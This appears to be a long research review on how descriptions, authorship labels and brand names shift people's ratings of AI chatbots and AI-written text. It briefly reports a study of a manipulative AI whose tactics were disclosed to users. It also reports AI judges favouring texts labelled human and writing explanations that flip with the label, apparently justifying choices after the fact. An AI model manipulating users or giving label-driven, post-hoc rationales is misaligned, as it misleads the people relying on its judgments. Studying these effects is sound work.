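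A good quality can also backfire by making a bad act more suspicious. In Sigall and Ostrove (1975), people choosing a punishment for a woman who had committed a burglary were more lenient if she was attractive. When the crime was a swindle, which good looks might have helped her commit, they were no more lenient if she was attractive and, if anything, harsher. Warmth might likewise raise a chatbot's grades until someone suspects it of manipulation, and then lower them.

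### Where halo effects are weak or missing

Some large recent experiments have found little or no halo effect from good looks. In Franzen and Wöhner's *Is the evaluation of performance gender specific?* (2026), about 3,000 Swiss students each graded a two-minute talk by one of four AI-generated presenters, who used the same scripts. On a scale from 1 to 6, the more attractive man scored 0.41 higher than the less attractive man, but the more attractive woman had no such advantage. In a second experiment, 1,390 members of the Swiss public watched real actors. The better-looking man had no advantage, and the better-looking woman got a slightly lower grade.

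However, viewers rated the two artificial men 2.9 points apart in attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 10, while the other three pairs differed by only about one point. The bonus therefore appeared only where the difference in looks was large. Students also found the less attractive man less likable, so something other than his looks could explain the bonus.

Makin and colleagues found almost no halo effect from attractiveness, and their result is harder to dismiss. They gave 302 psychology students a description of a fictional student accused of plagiarism, with an attractive or an unattractive photograph. The photograph made a very large difference to ratings of attractiveness (d = 2.1) but almost none to ratings of guilt, deserved punishment and seriousness (d between 0.02 and 0.05). A similar test with 42 psychology researchers also found no effect, though that sample was too small to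 rule out a modest one. The photograph wasn't on the screen while participants gave their ratings, which may have weakened its influence. Makin and colleagues warn that if researchers mostly publish experiments that find an effect, halo effects will seem stronger and more universal than they are.

Another replication, *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022), had 547 participants. People whom others generally considered attractive didn't make significantly better impressions, but participants thought better of someone's personality when they personally found that person attractive. The halo effect could run from looks to personality, or the reverse, as with the Belgian lecturer.

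Attractiveness still affects ratings when people have little other information. In *What is beautiful is still good*, 2,748 participants rated photographs of faces, and the same face seemed more intelligent and trustworthy with a beauty filter. Those participants had to guess intelligence from a face, whereas the students judging plagiarism had a description of what the accused had done.

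## Do people rate an AI differently after hearing about its character?

In two experiments, reading a short description of a chatbot still affected how people rated it after they had talked to it for half an hour, even though a conversation that long reveals far more than a photograph of a face does. A flattering description raised the chatbot's ratings in one experiment, but some kinds of praise lowered them in the other.

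### A caring chatbot and a manipulative one

For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers randomly split them into thirds. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions did not change how either chatbot worked.

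After about half an hour, participants rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot from 1 to 7. These are the averages for GPT-3, by the description that people had read:

| Statement about the chatbot | No motives | Manipulative | Caring | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
| It gives effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
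| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| It often made no sense | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 0.57 |

If the groups were of equal size, the gap between "caring" and "manipulative" is about d = 0.8 for trust, 0.7 for empathy and 0.5 for effective advice. The evidence for the effect on advice is weaker, because participants rated twelve such statements, and a p-value of 0.019 isn't very unusual among that many even if the description had no effect. The description made no clear difference to whether people thought the chatbot talked nonsense or repeated itself. This fits the prediction from moral psychology that a reputation for manipulation affects judgments of honesty more than judgments of grammar.

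It is hard to tell whether the kind description raised the ratings or the others lowered them, because everyone in the experiment read some description, and "no motives" may itself make a mental health chatbot sound cold. The "no motives" and "manipulative" groups gave similar ratings for empathy and advice, but the "manipulative" group gave clearly lower ratings for trust.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants who had read that the chatbot cared believed it, compared with 79% of those who had read that it had no motives and 44% of those who had read that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that the warning about manipulation made people generally suspicious, so they formed their own opinion. Many people may also have started with a good opinion of AI, since most of the metaphors for AI that Cheng and colleagues collected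 portrayed it as both warm and competent.

Those percentages are probably too high for some of the groups. Because the ratings were whole numbers, each average must equal a whole number divided by the size of the group. The published averages fit a group of 16 people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative and a group of 15 who thought ELIZA was caring, but about fifty people had read each description of each chatbot. So the 88% can't apply to ELIZA's users, and fewer than a third of the GPT-3 users who had read the warning can have believed it, unless the researchers counted belief in some other way.

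With ELIZA, the descriptions had almost no effect. The average rating for trust was between 1.8 and 2.1 in all three groups, and the average for effective advice was between 1.0 and 1.3. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that descriptions matter more for a more sophisticated AI. Another explanation is that ELIZA was too bad for the descriptions to matter. Its users agreed strongly that it often made no sense (above 6 out of 7), so the warning could hardly lower its ratings, and hearing that it cared didn't raise them much. A simple chatbot that did its job well might have given a different result.

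### When belief changes the conversation

GPT-3 wrote each reply in response to the conversation so far, so a user's tone could affect the chatbot's. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who expect kindness write more warmly, the chatbot answers in the same tone, and the answer confirms their expectation. Suspicious users could likewise get colder replies that confirm their suspicion.

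To look for the loop, the researchers used two automatic tools to score each message's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and checked whether the scores rose or fell as conversations went on. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, messages from both sides became more negative by roughly 0.002 per message, or only about 0.1 over fifty messages. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, clearly by one tool's scores (p = 0.04) and less clearly by the other's (p = 0.06), but the users' messages showed no trend. The evidence for a friendly loop is therefore weaker than for a hostile one. ELIZA's conversations showed neither loop.

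A more basic problem with this analysis is that the researchers grouped people by the motive they saw in the chatbot after the conversation, not by the description they had been randomly assigned. Cold replies could have convinced someone that the chatbot was manipulative, rather than the belief causing the cold replies. The same problem affects the largest gaps in the study. People who decided that GPT-3 was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, while those who decided it was manipulative rated it at 2.38. That difference is about twice the gap between the randomly assigned groups (5.13 and 3.81), and some of it probably reflects how well the conversation went.

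*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a newer study of how people bring subjective personal questions to language models, rules out that problem by measuring beliefs before the conversation. Participants gave a metaphor for AI and then talked to an AI. Those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of treating the AI as an oracle in at least one message. The study didn't assign the metaphors at random, so lonelier or more trusting people may both think of AI as warm and ask it different questions. Still, people who think of AI differently do seem to write different things to it.

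As in any same-system experiment, then, some of the higher ratings for the "caring" chatbot may come from better replies.

### A travel agent modeled on a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the AI's side of the conversation more constant by having people play the AI. Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they thought was a travel bot. Five customer-support workers wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had read. The workers searched a fixed database of flights and hotels, wrote in a neutral tone, used templates for common exchanges, and admitted when they lacked information.

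Each participant first read that the bot was modeled after one of four characters, or read no description. The researchers had chosen the characters by asking other people how warm and competent such a bot would be:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| **Cold** | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that a human was typing, which left 140 participants, or 28 per description. On scales from 1 to 5, people expected the incompetent characters to be less usable than the competent ones (2.41 against 3.10) and the cold characters to be less warm than the warm ones (2.71 against 3.53). People who read no description expected nearly as much usability (2.99) and warmth (3.35) as those who read a flattering one, which again suggests that people picture an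 AI favorably by default.

After the conversation, the ratings for competence had reversed:

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Low-competence character | High-competence character |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The ratings showed a contrast effect. People who had expected the bot to be like a toddler or a teenager found it easier to use, and were keener to use it again, than people who had expected it to be like an executive or a professional.

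Warmth had the opposite effect, but only on one measure. People were more willing to cooperate with the warm characters than with the cold ones (4.23 against 3.85). The character's warmth made no clear difference to how usable they found the bot, whether they wanted to keep using it, or how warm they thought it had been (3.64 after a warm description and 3.50 after a cold one).

The researchers sorted the words in the chat logs into categories such as positive emotion and found no significant differences between the groups. They infer that the descriptions caused the different ratings, rather than the content of the conversations. That is plausible for competence, but conversations with the warm characters differed in length. People wrote or read more words in them (101 on average, compared with 82) and spent about four minutes longer on them. These people may have been more willing to cooperate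 because they had explored more of what the bot could do.

### Why might warmth and competence work differently?

The results for competence fit the proposal that people contrast their experience with their expectations when the gap between the two is obvious. Users can easily see whether a travel bot has found a suitable flight. Someone who expected it to be like a toddler will readily notice when it succeeds, while someone who expected a trained professional will notice each question it can't answer. Warmth is harder to check. The workers wrote neutral replies, which can look friendly or businesslike depending on what the reader expects, so there is more room for assimilation.

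But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people who had expected a warm bot remembered it as only slightly warmer than people who had expected a cold one. Those who had expected a cold bot raised their rating from 2.71 to 3.50, while those who had expected a warm one barely changed theirs, from 3.53 to 3.64. At least for warmth, experience seems to have mostly replaced the description. The difference in cooperation may have another cause. The measure combined willingness to cooperate with the AI and willingness to help it, and people may feel they ought to help a toddler even if they don't see it as especially warm.

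The samples are also too small to settle the matter. Each comparison of warm with cold, or of low with high competence, had about 56 people on each side. Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect of competence on usability is about d = 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from about 0.1 to 0.9. The effect of warmth on cooperation is about 0.4, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The effect on perceived warmth is 0.1, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.5, so it could be as large as the effect on cooperation. Khadpe and colleagues planned for 125 participants based on a calculation for a very small effect (f = 0.05). This seems to be a mistake, since detecting an effect that small would take several thousand people.

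Their second experiment tried to trace how ratings change as expectations rise. With about 20 people per description, they used five warm characters of increasing competence and a group with no description:

| Character | Intention to keep using the bot | Willingness to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 4.42 | 4.50 |
| Middle schooler | – | 3.52 |
| Young student | 3.55 | 3.82 |
| Recent graduate | 3.45 | 3.95 |
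| Trained professional | 3.35 | 3.87 |

Khadpe and colleagues describe a steady fall in people's intention to keep using the bot as its expected competence rises. But every significant difference between characters involved the toddler, and the paper shows the middle schooler's score for intention only on a graph. Willingness to cooperate is lowest for the middle schooler and then rises with expected competence. A toddler that can compare flights may be funny or charming in a way that a student isn't. Since the toddler was also one of the two low-competence characters in the first experiment, it could account for much of the contrast effect there too.

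The results are also hard to explain by disappointment, because people who had expected a competent bot rated its usability higher on average after using it (3.58) than they had expected to (3.10). The bot just exceeded their expectations by less than it exceeded those of people who had expected a toddler or a teenager. Low expectations made a good bot look better, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a praised bot performs badly.

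People also say they are less likely to try a system that is described modestly. In a third experiment, 80 people read one of the original four descriptions without using the bot and rated how likely they were to try it. High-competence characters scored 2.95 and low-competence ones 1.50. Warm characters also scored higher than cold ones (2.48 against 1.96). A company that wants users therefore has a reason to praise its system, even if the praise later lowers its ratings somewhat. Outside a laboratory, the description could also affect who rates the system, since people who aren't attracted by it never use the system and so never rate it.

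The two studies' results on warmth seem to conflict. Describing the AI as caring clearly raised ratings of empathy in the mental health study, while a warm character did little for ratings of warmth in the travel study. One possible reason is that "It cares about your well-being" states a motive, whereas "toddler" only hints at one. Another is that empathy matters more in a conversation about stress than in a hotel search. GPT-3 may also have written more warmly to people who expected it to, while the travel workers had instructions to stay neutral.

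### What newer experiments add

GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, and the travel bot was a person using a small database. A better chatbot makes fewer obvious mistakes that could contradict a flattering description, which might make assimilation more common. It also responds more closely to a user's tone, so any feedback loop could be stronger. Newer experiments have tested some of this, but mostly with descriptions of an AI's abilities rather than its motives.

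Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before using the model, each person saw a page that presented it accurately, as a better model from the same company, or as a worse one. They then used it for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

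Before the tasks, people who had seen an inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had seen a deflated one rated it at 4.79 (d = 0.66). The gap narrowed after the tasks but didn't close. Only the weaker models could have an inflated description and only the stronger ones a deflated one, so the people with the higher opinion were, on average, using the worse models.

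That looks like assimilation, but the same people also showed signs of contrast. After the letter task, they rated whether the model had fallen short of their expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). The average was 2.37 for people given a deflated description and 2.06 for those given an inflated one. So a model can exceed someone's expectations and still get a lower rating than one that met higher expectations. Whether a description seems to help or hurt may therefore depend on how researchers word the question. The travel study asked about usability and future use, and people may base their answers to such questions partly on how pleasantly surprised they were.

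Morabito and colleagues also found that the description changed how people worked. On the letter task, people given an inflated description sent more and shorter messages, often just telling the model to try again, and submitted text closer to its wording. Those given a deflated description wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, though the model people actually used did. The quality of people's work also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. The researchers conclude that people rate the experience and not the output, but GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human raters (average correlation 0.30). With such a noisy measure of quality, the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship.

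Two other studies avoid the problem of diverging conversations. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 students for an imaginary job. Trained coders then scored each student's answers for conciseness and signs of anxiety, and prepared advice. The researchers presented this feedback as the work of an AI. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI from 150 interviews, and the other half read that Meta had built it from 63 million news articles. The coders scored the interviews before the students read either description, so the description couldn't influence the feedback.

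Students who thought the AI was advanced agreed more with its advice, were more willing to apply it, and moved further toward the AI's scores when they rated their own answers a second time. Based on the published ranks, a randomly chosen student from this group would agree with the advice more than one from the other group about 69% of the time. Self-reported trust in the system didn't differ significantly, although 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

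Here competence produced assimilation, the reverse of the result with the travel bot. The task may explain the difference, since it is much harder to judge whether an anxiety score of 62 is correct than whether a bot has found a hotel with breakfast. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) also found assimilation when they changed people's expectations of suggestions of equal quality. Across two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, higher expectations led to better ratings, and the distortion was larger when the suggestion's real quality was further from what people had expected. That last result counts against the idea that a large gap turns assimilation into contrast, at least for suggestions whose quality isn't obvious.

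Research on motives and personality has moved more slowly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people watched a video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated the extent to which such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as forming intentions or feeling tired. The companion video affected which capacities people attributed to the models, but this doesn't show that people would grade the models' answers differently.

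*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the closest recent test of bad motives, used a manipulative AI and pointed out its tactics to some participants but not others. The disclosures lowered ratings of the AI's character more than they lowered people's intention to rely on its advice, and participants seem to have doubted its trustworthiness more than its competence. But the disclosures were accurate, so the lower ratings may have been a fair response to the AI's behavior.

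## Does the same text get a lower grade when people think an AI wrote it?

In most same-text experiments on AI, researchers tell some people that an AI wrote a text and others that a human wrote it, without adding descriptions like "caring" or "trained professional". On average, people grade the text slightly lower when they think an AI wrote it. But some experiments show no clear gap, and in others the label reverses which of two texts people prefer.

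### Advice after a breakup

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied both the label and the real author, so the two effects can be compared. They used 50 messages that people wrote to a friend facing a breakup and 50 that GPT-4 wrote for the same purpose. Each of 500 participants read five messages. Half believed that humans had written all five, and the other half believed that an AI had.

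Participants rated how satisfied they would be to receive the advice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.91 under the human label and 3.60 under the AI label (d = 0.26). The AI label also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings, from 3.41 to 3.08 (d = 0.21). The real author affected satisfaction about twice as much as the label did, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46 (d = 0.53).

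An earlier experiment by the same team, with 641 participants, found no clear effect of the label on satisfaction (p = 0.038, against a preset threshold of 0.01). But the labels in that experiment were easy to miss. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people who started because they couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page next to a picture of a person or a robot, and far fewer people failed this recall check.

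Festor and colleagues' data seem to fit a small penalty for the AI label better than their conclusion that people mostly resist a bias against AI advice. Even in the first experiment, the AI label produced the lowest average for both kinds of author on all four questions. The penalty may have been small because the researchers had picked the messages that earlier readers found most human, so participants who were told that an AI wrote a message would have found little in the text to confirm it.

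### When the label changes the winner

Labels can have a larger effect when graders choose between two texts with different labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people chose GPT-4's passages over Queneau's 55.3% of the time without labels, but this small lead disappeared when they saw the true authors' names.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found a much larger shift with more ordinary writing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared a human's text with an AI's. Each pair was a Wikipedia article's introduction and an AI's rephrasing of it, two summaries of a news article, or two persuasive passages. The workers could barely tell which texts were human. Without labels, 51.2% preferred the AI's rephrasing. That share rose to 68.4% when the rephrasing was labeled "Human Generated" and fell to 35.2% when it was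 correctly labeled as AI-generated.

The answers in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) were less evenly matched. 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as why bugs fly into lights. They chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% of the time with correct labels. Participants were paid to take an online survey, although the paper calls it a field experiment. The evidence for the shift is modest. Comparing the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this treats every choice as independent even though each person made several. The paper's own tests group people only by gender, which leaves too few groups for a reliable result, so its claims that men and programmers reacted more strongly are doubtful.

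This table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI's text:

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 |
| Persuasive writing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 |
| Popular questions (*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*) | 71 | 67 | – |

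In the first four rows, graders had only a slight preference between the texts, and the labels changed the winner or produced a near tie. In the last row, the AI's answers led by a wide margin, and disclosure only reduced the lead. The breakup advice resembles the last row. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's messages led the human ones by 0.48 points without labels, 0.27 when every message was labeled correctly, and 0.61 when the labels were reversed. The leads without labels measure what graders liked when they didn't know the author, which is not quite the same as quality. For example, the AI answers to popular questions were longer on average, and people may have preferred longer answers.

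It isn't clear why the labels influenced the Mechanical Turk workers more than twice as much as the readers of Queneau. The workers may have put in less effort. They earned 42 cents for a typical rephrasing task and had little reason to study two similar paragraphs when they could simply go by the label. Haverals and Martin saw a hint of this in their own data, where people took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them.

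### AI judges and literary style

Haverals and Martin gave the same passages and labels to 13 AI models, and the labels affected the models' choices more than people's. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The difference between true and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points, 2.5 times the difference for people. Cohen's h was 0.70 for the models overall and ranged from 0.40 to 1.50 for individual models, so the labels affected even the least affected model more than they affected people on average (0.28).

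Queneau's fame can't explain all of this, because the models still preferred the "human" text when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". GPT-4's writing wasn't the cause either, since the gap was still 25.8 points in a second study, in which 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages by all 14 of them.

One of the styles, the lipogram, forbids the letter "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Queneau's English translator followed it, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it under the correct label and 6 of 33 under the human label, but the groups are small enough that this drop could be chance. The result is some evidence that human graders can ignore a label when a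 text plainly fails the task.

The models' explanations for their choices also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version when the labels were correct, but called the same words excessive when the version was labeled as AI-written. When a model discussed the rules of a style under both sets of labels, its argument switched to supporting the other text about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may be justifications rather than the real reasons.

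Zhu and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from human ego, because people don't want to give up their creative superiority. But the models show the bias too, and they have no obvious pride to defend, so a grader apparently doesn't need a personal stake in the answer to have it. The models may have learned the bias from human writing, or from training that rewards agreement with human preferences, as Haverals and Martin suggest.

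### How reliable is the penalty?

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, covers the largest set of experiments on people, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants in total. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosing AI authorship lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5.0 would get about 4.7.

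*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes several attempts to remove the penalty. The researchers varied whether a story was in the first or third person and whether its characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They told some readers to judge the writing as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. They also tested award-winning stories by human authors. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty, and readers were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool.

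An earlier draft by the same three researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (March 2023), reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on evaluations. People's attitudes may have changed as they got used to ChatGPT, or the earlier work may have missed a small effect. An experiment in which each person rates one text needs about 250 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.25.

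Several null results come from studies well below that size. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people a very short story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some read that the author was Claude, some read that it was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and some saw no author named. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.52 for Claude, 4.72 for Taylor and 4.37 with no author. The gap between Claude and Taylor is about d = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.45. That interval includes both no penalty and a penalty larger than the one Festor and colleagues found.

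*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) tested whether people think less of a text message if AI helped write it. Each of 26 participants rated 18 messages from 0 to 10. A third of the messages were labeled as AI-assisted, a third as unassisted, and a third had no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. But messages labeled as unassisted scored 0.33 points higher on clarity (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.84), so the title is stronger than the data support. Most participants were university students in technical subjects, who may like AI more than most people do.

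*The Effects of AI Attribution Source Priming and Story Topic* (Waddell, 2026) found that the declared author of a news story made no significant difference to most measures. This null result is harder to dismiss because the study had 820 participants, enough to detect a d of 0.25 fairly reliably. Two meta-analyses suggest that the effect on news is real but small. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found a small penalty for the credibility of both the article and its source. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang) reviewed 30 experiments and also found a small credibility penalty, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself.

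The two meta-analyses disagree about how an article's actual author affects the penalty. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a human had written the article, while Wang and Huang found a more negative effect on evaluations when a machine had. Wang and Huang's result may be due to older automated articles being stilted enough to confirm readers' suspicions, but that is only a guess. So it is unclear whether better AI writing makes the penalty larger or smaller.

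Earlier experiments suggested that people penalize advice they attribute to AI. Festor and colleagues describe a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper by Reis, Reis and Kunde in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had helped produce it. In other studies that Festor and colleagues review, people preferred AI-written advice or emotional support, but less strongly once they believed it came from an AI.

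Nearly all the people in these experiments were members of the public or students, not professional graders.

### What makes the penalty larger or smaller?

The size of the penalty seems to depend on which quality people rate. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, found small penalties for how people perceived images and responded to them emotionally, but a moderate one for the meaning they found in them. This makes sense if people think that an artist puts meaning into a work. Readers seem to find something similar lacking in AI-labeled stories. According to Dolan, perceived authenticity was the strongest explanation for the lower ratings in the experiments by Raj and colleagues.

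Emotional content may work in the same way. Festor and colleagues found that the AI label clearly lowered ratings of whether the author shared the friend's feelings, but they found weaker evidence (p = 0.04) that it lowered ratings of whether the author recognized those feelings. They also cite a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues in which people who thought an AI was replying to them saw less shared emotion and less concern in the reply. Readers can check from the text whether the author recognized a feeling, but whether the author shares it depends on what the author is, so rating an AI lower on shared feelings may be a reasonable inference rather than a bias.

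People also infer effort from the label. Participants in the study by Todasco and Cesare guessed the short story had taken J. Taylor 148 minutes to write and Claude 6 minutes. Those who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more (a correlation of 0.29), though people who enjoy a story may also assume it took longer. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the label greatly changed the guesses but barely changed the ratings. The amount of work people attribute to the AI may still matter. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), ratings of essays and stories dropped especially when readers learned that AI had generated new content.

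That study also found that disclosure often made ratings more varied, as one would expect if people disagree about AI. In Todasco and Cesare's study, people who felt more positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the story "by Claude" but only slightly more willing to recommend the one "by Taylor". People with a low opinion of AI preferred Taylor's, while enthusiasts showed no such preference. An average penalty of 0.2 points may therefore combine a larger penalty from some graders with none from others, and the result of a comparison could depend on whom a company hires to grade. Festor and colleagues report that their results stayed the same when they adjusted for attitudes to AI, but that adjustment doesn't test whether the label affects skeptics more.

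The effect can also depend on the other items people see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical profiles of Airbnb hosts. Believing that an AI wrote a profile lowered people's trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. This could help explain why labels had such large effects on the choices in the table, where people saw both labels at once. However, a mix isn't necessary, since participants in the second breakup experiment saw only one label and still gave the AI lower ratings.

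People still guess who made a work when it has no label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who look at unlabeled pictures tend to credit the ones they like to humans. So when researchers compare an AI label with no label, the group without a label includes both guesses that a human made the work and guesses that an AI did.

A lower rating also doesn't always change what people do. In an experiment by Abel, 654 people assessed a short story and said how much they would pay, or work, to finish reading it. They rated it lower when it had an AI label, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much to continue. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing. In *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026), people in the United States and the Netherlands evaluated public health slogans. Those who thought an AI had written the slogans found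 the task less meaningful, and the label also affected how much effort people were willing to put in. If that carries over to paid grading, people who know they are checking an AI's work might check it differently.

### "AI" is only a category

These experiments compare AI with humans, so they are most relevant where graders also compare the two, as in *Remote Labor Index*. A penalty of d = 0.26 could matter there if the work is close to the pass mark.

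In training, graders usually know that an AI wrote both answers, so an equal penalty on both doesn't affect which one they choose. The penalty also can't show whether graders would treat an AI with a reputation for honesty differently from one with a reputation for manipulation, because both are AIs.

A few of the experiments varied the AI's reputation. Raj and colleagues had some participants read about AI's impressive abilities before they rated a story, and in other versions gave the AI a name and a gender. Neither change reliably reduced the penalty. This might mean that, at least for fiction, whether the author is an AI matters more than the AI's reputation. But people can think an AI is capable without trusting its motives, and the researchers were measuring the gap between an AI and a human author. To find out whether graders favor one AI system over another, researchers have to tell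 them that both answers came from an AI and vary only which AI they name.

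## Do an AI's maker, nationality or political reputation matter?

Consumer researchers have tested the effect of brand names since at least the 1960s by serving people the same drink with and without its label.

### Beer and cola

In *Influence of Beer Brand Identification on Taste Perception* (1964), Allison and Uhl had 326 men who regularly drank beer rate several brands at home, first from unlabeled bottles and later from labeled ones. Without labels, the men rated most of the beers about the same and generally didn't favor their usual brand. With labels, they gave higher ratings overall and tended to prefer their usual brand. Because everyone drank the unlabeled beer first, the overall rise could have had causes other than the labels. But the order wouldn't explain why the men preferred their usual beer only when they could read its name.

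In one taste test in *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks*, McClure, Li and colleagues (2004) gave people two cups of Coca-Cola. One cup had a Coke label, and the researchers said the other might hold Coke or Pepsi. People tended to prefer the labeled cup. In the same test with Pepsi, the label made no clear difference. In brain scans, a picture of a Coke can before a sip of Coke increased activity in areas associated with memory, while a picture of a Pepsi can had no such effect. The study had only 67 participants, divided into several groups, so the comparison between the brands is rough. Still, it suggests that the effect of a name depends on what people associate with it, and that an experiment with one AI company's name may not predict the effect of another's.

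Unlike a drink, an AI's answer can be wrong, and a grader can sometimes catch the error regardless of the label. Drinkers had trouble telling beer brands apart without labels, and Zhu and colleagues found that AI labels also had large effects on how people judged texts they could barely tell apart. If AI brands work similarly, a model's name should matter most when its answers closely resemble its rivals'.

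### Grading an answer with a model's name on it

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, in which people grade the same answer under different model names, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers have shown model names to AI judges, with conflicting results. The names shifted many votes in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) but barely changed judges' preference for their own answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

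People who say that AI brands matter often have in mind evidence like Pulse Labs' *AIQXL-1* (2023), a commercial study of 416 users of chatbots such as GPT-4 and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time). Each person used one named chatbot for two or three minutes and rated it, then chose between pairs of answers without names. Among people who had rated GPT-4 highly, 36% preferred Bard's answers and 11% preferred GPT-4's. Fans of the older GPT-3.5 also preferred Bard's, by 41% to 14%.

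These figures don't show that the brand changed anyone's opinion. People tried only one named chatbot, so they could have liked GPT-4's answers and still preferred Bard's once they saw both. They also chose their own questions in the first part but not in the second. Pulse Labs doesn't report how many fans GPT-4 had or what the other 53% of them preferred. The result also fits poorly with the company's overall finding that people chose GPT-4's answers 62% of the time in blind comparisons. To measure a brand effect, Pulse Labs would have needed to show some people the same pairs of answers with the names attached.

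People certainly have different opinions of AI products. The polling company YouGov asked users in the United Kingdom about their satisfaction between March and July 2026, and the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) surveyed 2,711 adults in the United States earlier that year. This table combines scores from TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* and McIntyre (2026), in *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey*:

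| Product | YouGov, UK (net score) | ACSI, US (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 56.2 | 73 |
| Gemini | 46.5 | 76 |
| ChatGPT | 46.0 | 73 |
| Copilot | 37.2 | 74 |
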